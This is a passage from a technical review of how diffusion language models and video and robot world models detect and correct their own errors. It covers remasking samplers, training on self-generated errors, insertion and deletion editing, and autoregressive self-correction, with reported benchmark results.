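Suppose a model writes that a train leaves at 9:15, takes two hours and arrives at 10:15. Any change to this text is a revision, even one that makes it worse. Changing the arrival to 11:15 makes the text coherent, and so does changing the departure to 8:15. But if the train really leaves at 9:45, both versions are false, and rereading them won't reveal the error. To find it, the model has to know the timetable or look it up.

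Some problems contain everything needed to check an answer. In a sudoku, two 7s in the same row prove that something is wrong, although they don't show which 7 to change. But most text describes a world outside itself, so a correction can improve it without making it true.

Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, show that the number of corrections is only loosely related to their value. They replaced the last stage of a diffusion language model, which turns vectors into words, with a much simpler one that chose the same word 97% of the time. They then restored the original choice for half of the words that differed, selecting that half by several different rules. Another language model rated the text as more natural when they restored rare words first than when they chose at random, and as less natural when they started with the words the original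 stage had chosen with the least confidence. In a summarisation test, restoring rare words first brought the summaries closer to reference summaries, but the test could not show whether they became more faithful to the articles.

### Why masked diffusion keeps its mistakes

In standard masked diffusion, $r$ is zero because revealed tokens are final. The network also gets no training in detecting wrong tokens, because the visible tokens during training always come from real text.

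Some remedies change only the sampler. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReMDM, which masks some of the revealed tokens again so that the model can predict them with more context. ReMDM works with existing masked diffusion models, and the text it generates improves with more steps.

Most revealed tokens are right, so other methods try to hide only the doubtful ones. WINO predicts each revealed token again from the text around it and hides the token if its probability falls below a threshold. For example, each word in "San Angeles" is unlikely given the other. But a model can be confident in a mistake and then write text that fits it, so this check can miss the mistake. CORE temporarily hides some of the surrounding text and flags tokens whose prediction changes. *CORE* reports a gain of over 9% in the accuracy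 of generated code.

*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared WINO and two similar methods with Fast-dLLM, which reveals every token above a confidence threshold and never revises them. It tested each method at its best setting, using LLaDA and Dream on two mathematics and two programming tests. With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, WINO beat Fast-dLLM by an average of 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, differences small enough to be due to chance. With blocks of 128 tokens, its lead grew to 1.3 and 1.5 points, but it still scored lower than Fast-dLLM did with the shorter blocks. Most of remasking's benefit therefore came from recovering accuracy lost by using long blocks.

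To find out why WINO helped so little, Frković and colleagues first checked its shortcut of predicting all the revealed tokens again in one pass. A version that hid each token separately and reran the network needed about 14 times as many passes and did no better. They then found that LLaDA filled in a hidden token with the same token 75 to 90% of the time, and Dream 80 to 95%. Neither hiding the neighbouring tokens too nor sampling the replacement at random helped. They conclude that the obstacle is the model, not the rule for choosing tokens.

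Many of these tokens may have been correct, since a correct word can be improbable. The slower version cannot show whether they were, because it also measures only the model's confidence. The share of tokens that came back unchanged was nearly the same in right and wrong answers, which is consistent with low confidence being a poor sign of error.

Remasking helped more when the first draft was rougher. dUltra uses a learned policy that reveals tokens partly at random and generates text in fewer passes. Adding WINO, a remasking method, raised its accuracy by 3.2 points with about two extra passes.

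Comparisons between these methods also depend on the test settings. When Shah and Chakraborty (2026), in *CaRE*, gave seven remasking methods the same number of passes, several published rankings reversed. Sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, accounted for most of the variation in how closely the text resembled human writing.

A better rule for revealing and hiding tokens can still improve a fixed model's answers. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) left LLaDA unchanged and trained a separate network of about 300,000 parameters to decide which tokens to reveal, keep or hide. They rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it outscored every other policy they compared on mathematics and code within the budgets they tested. The network also controls the order in which LLaDA reveals tokens, so some of the gain may come from the order rather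 than from correcting mistakes.

### Training on the model's own errors

If the model itself limits error correction, training it on flawed text should help. In *Revise, Don’t Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and Fu (2026) found that LLaDA tends to reproduce its own wrong tokens when allowed to revise them, which they call preservation bias. They trained it further on inputs containing its own prediction errors and used a sampler that allows revision. With 64 denoising steps, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 68.3% on GSM8K and from 14.0% to 29.3% on HumanEval. The starting scores are low, though. St Sauver measured 75.6% for LLaDA on GSM8K with other settings, so the new training may partly recover quality that LLaDA lost by generating with few steps.

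*When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) separates the effects of training and revision more cleanly. Its method, PURL, trains a model on sequences that mix the model's own errors with correct tokens, so that it learns to fix the errors and leave the rest alone. The researchers then kept the trained network and the rule for revealing tokens fixed and compared runs with and without revision. The runs with revision did better with the same number of passes. As with the two-pass robot policy, revision helps only a network that was trained on imperfect drafts.

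Other methods differ mainly in how the model learns that a token is wrong. *Learn from Your Mistakes* feeds a network's outputs back as training inputs, with the correct text as the reference. Huang (2026), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, adds a reinforcement learning stage that rewards whole generation runs. Comparing a draft with a reference text teaches the model what people would have written, while rewarding correct answers can also reinforce solutions that nobody wrote down.

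### Inserting and deleting words

Suppose the model writes "the cat on the mat mat" instead of "the cat sat on the mat". If it can only replace words, it has to change "on", the second "the" and the first "mat", and a longer sentence would need more changes. If it can also insert and delete words, it can add "sat" and remove the extra "mat".

In *Beyond Replacement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) added these operations to LLaDA2.1, a 16-billion-parameter diffusion model that could already replace revealed tokens. To produce training examples, a program finds the longest sequence of words that the draft and the correct text share in the same order, here "the cat on the mat". It then labels the differences, giving "on" an insertion label because a word is missing before it, and the last "mat" a deletion label. When the model predicts an insertion, the sampler puts a mask there, and a later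 pass fills it. Training has several stages, in which the model's own predictions form part of the next draft.

The table compares this model with one that had the same starting point and training data but could only replace tokens. In the first five rows, the models reveal only tokens above a confidence threshold. In the last row, they fill every gap in a block at once and have to fix the result afterwards.

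| Test | Replacement only | With insertion and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning) | 32.9 | 44.0 |
| Olympiad (mathematics) | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Average of 12, every gap filled at once | 27.5 | 47.2 |

Editing helped on seven tests and hurt on five, including all three in mathematics. Programs may benefit because a missing bracket or line shifts everything after it, while a mistake in a proof is more often a wrong idea than a missing word. The last row shows a large improvement in repair, but 47.2 is still below the 54.9 that the replacement-only model reached by revealing tokens more carefully to avoid mistakes.

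LLaDA 2.2, a larger model from Ant Group with about 100 billion parameters, uses the same kind of editing for agent tasks. The South Korean news site OhmyNews, summarising the technical report, says editing raised the share of problems the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, from 35.8% to 44.4%. If the developers only switched editing off in a model trained to rely on it, the comparison may overstate the benefit, because a model trained without editing might have made fewer mistakes to begin with.

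Ant Group also used reinforcement learning that rewarded LLaDA 2.2 for successful tool calls, valid formats and completed tasks, so the model learned what to fix partly from feedback from its environment. OhmyNews reports that insertion was harder to learn than deletion. This makes sense, because the model has to infer a missing word from a gap in the meaning, whereas a surplus word is already in the text. LLaDA 2.2 still performs worse than autoregressive models on complex nested data and on long repairs to software repositories.

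Researchers disagree about whether to edit tokens directly. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) criticises the replacement step in LLaDA2.1 and instead turns suspect tokens back into masks. *DMax* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids committing to a token early by moving each position gradually from the vector for a mask to the vector for a word.

### Revision with an expert's guidance

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CaLR*, work on a diffusion model's hidden vectors instead of its tokens. For each training problem, a stronger model lists the steps of the solution and which steps depend on which. Cai and colleagues then choose a different answer $y^*$ and look for the smallest change $\delta$ to the hidden vectors $z$ that would make the network $f$ give that answer:

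$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(z+\delta),y^*\big)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the answer $y^*$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large changes. Training also penalises the network if $\delta^*$ alters links that are not in the expert's list. For example, in a problem about the area of a circle inside a triangle, the area should depend on the side lengths, not the reverse.

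CaLR scores 88.2% on GSM8K, against 70.3% for LLaDA and 85.4% for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. This is weak evidence that a diffusion model can find its own mistakes, because the information about which steps matter comes from the expert, much as the helpful plans in St Sauver's experiments came from Claude. Cai and colleagues also claim to prove that one such revision can replace a long series of dependent steps. But their proof sketch moves the hidden vectors towards a known target outcome, which isn't available for a new problem, and assumes that the network has enough capacity.

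Penalising dependence on later steps may even be harmful in some tasks. On the star graph, diffusion models did well because they wrote the end of the path first and used it to choose the beginning.

### Language models that check their own reasoning

An autoregressive model cannot change a token either, but it can write a correction afterwards. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models could not reliably correct their reasoning when asked to review an answer without outside feedback. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) still takes this result as its starting point for prompted review.

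A review can easily do harm. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and its review fixes a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $c$. The review helps only if

$$(1-p)\,r>p\,c.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and revision fixes a fifth of its mistakes, revision improves accuracy only if $c$, the share of right answers it makes wrong, is below 2.2%. At the same correction rate, this limit is lower for more accurate models because they have fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil.

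Reinforcement learning can lead models to check their own work more often. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and a companion model, R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for following a required format. During training, its chains of thought grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps and try other methods. The 2023 result therefore describes models that had been asked to check their work but not trained to. The reward is outside feedback, but the model receives it only in training and has to solve new problems without it.

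A model can get better at checking its work without knowing more. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning often corrected the user but carried on from the same mistake in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of the gap, so the models evidently already had the knowledge to see the error. LLaDA's preservation bias may have a similar cause, since its training also lacked text in which earlier tokens were wrong.

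A correct final answer also does not always mean that the model corrected an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* takes a chain of thought that led to a right answer, changes one step, removes everything after that step and has the model continue. Sometimes the error spreads to the answer, and sometimes the model points it out and fixes it. In other cases the model ignores the altered step and still gives the right answer. The step then had no effect on the answer, so there was nothing to repair. Counting only final answers would count both of the last two cases as corrections.

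### Drift in rollouts

In video and robot models, errors are often small and continuous, such as a slight blur or an object a few pixels out of place. Let $d_t$ be the size of the error in frame $t$. If each prediction multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds a new error $b$, then

$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+b.$$

Suppose a rollout starts with no error, and each frame multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds $b$. When $a=0.9$, the error never exceeds $10b$, but when $a=1.1$, it passes $1{,}100b$ after 50 frames. Whether a rollout stays usable therefore depends less on the accuracy of a single prediction than on how the network handles a flawed input. Ordinary training gives the network only real frames as context, so it has no opportunity to learn to reduce the error in a flawed one.

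*Diffusion Forcing* (2024), by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, trains a model on sequences in which each frame has its own noise level. The model learns to predict the next frame from partly unreliable past frames. During a rollout, the sampler can mark the generated frames as slightly noisy, so the model does not rely on their exact details.

*Self Forcing* (2025), by Xun Huang and colleagues, trains a video model on its own errors instead of artificial noise. During training, the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames, as it will in use. The loss is computed on the whole video, so faults that appear only after many frames also affect training. Generating whole videos takes a lot of computation, so the method uses few denoising steps and backpropagates through only part of the process.

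Both methods can teach a model to bring a blurred or distorted frame back to a normal one, which keeps $a$ low for errors of that kind. They help much less when an error produces another normal frame. If a car should turn left but the model predicts that it goes straight, the street ahead looks as real as the one it should have taken, so nothing in the frame reveals the error. *Self Forcing* compares generated videos with the overall distribution of realistic videos, so it penalizes a plausible wrong turn only slightly. As with manifold adherence in robot policies, staying close to what is plausible prevents some failures but does not make the prediction correct.

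New observations can correct both kinds of error. V-JEPA 2-AC replans from a new camera image after each movement, so errors build up only over the few steps it predicts at a time. A single-pass predictor that receives frequent observations may therefore stay more accurate than a predictor that refines every frame but receives no new observations.

### What a correction says about a world model

A model can fix a mistake because the text is unusual, because a tool reported a failure, or because the mistake conflicts with the model's representation of the environment. Neither higher benchmark scores nor the share of damaged tokens that a model restores shows which explanation is correct.

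A better test would use mistakes that leave a plausible board. Suppose a model writes out the Othello board after each move, and a researcher changes the colour of one disc in the text. If the new board cannot occur in any game, the model might reject it only because it looks unfamiliar. If the board could occur in another game but not after these moves, the model has to work out the position to find the error. The researcher could then change the same disc in the network's internal representation to match the false text. If the correction depended on that representation, the model should no longer make it.

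Failing to correct a mistake is also weak evidence against a world model. Othello-GPT cannot take back a move, but when Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games, a trained probe could usually detect them from the network's activations. The models that needed the word "Wait" to correct their mistakes also had knowledge they did not use.

PURL's gains on sudoku are more likely than most to reflect a richer world model, because a wrong digit conflicts with the clues and rules, not just with how the text usually looks. But a network can notice two 7s in the same row by comparing digits within a single pass. Training on its own errors may therefore have taught the network to act on conflicts it already represented. Probing for those conflicts before and after the training would show whether the representation itself had improved.
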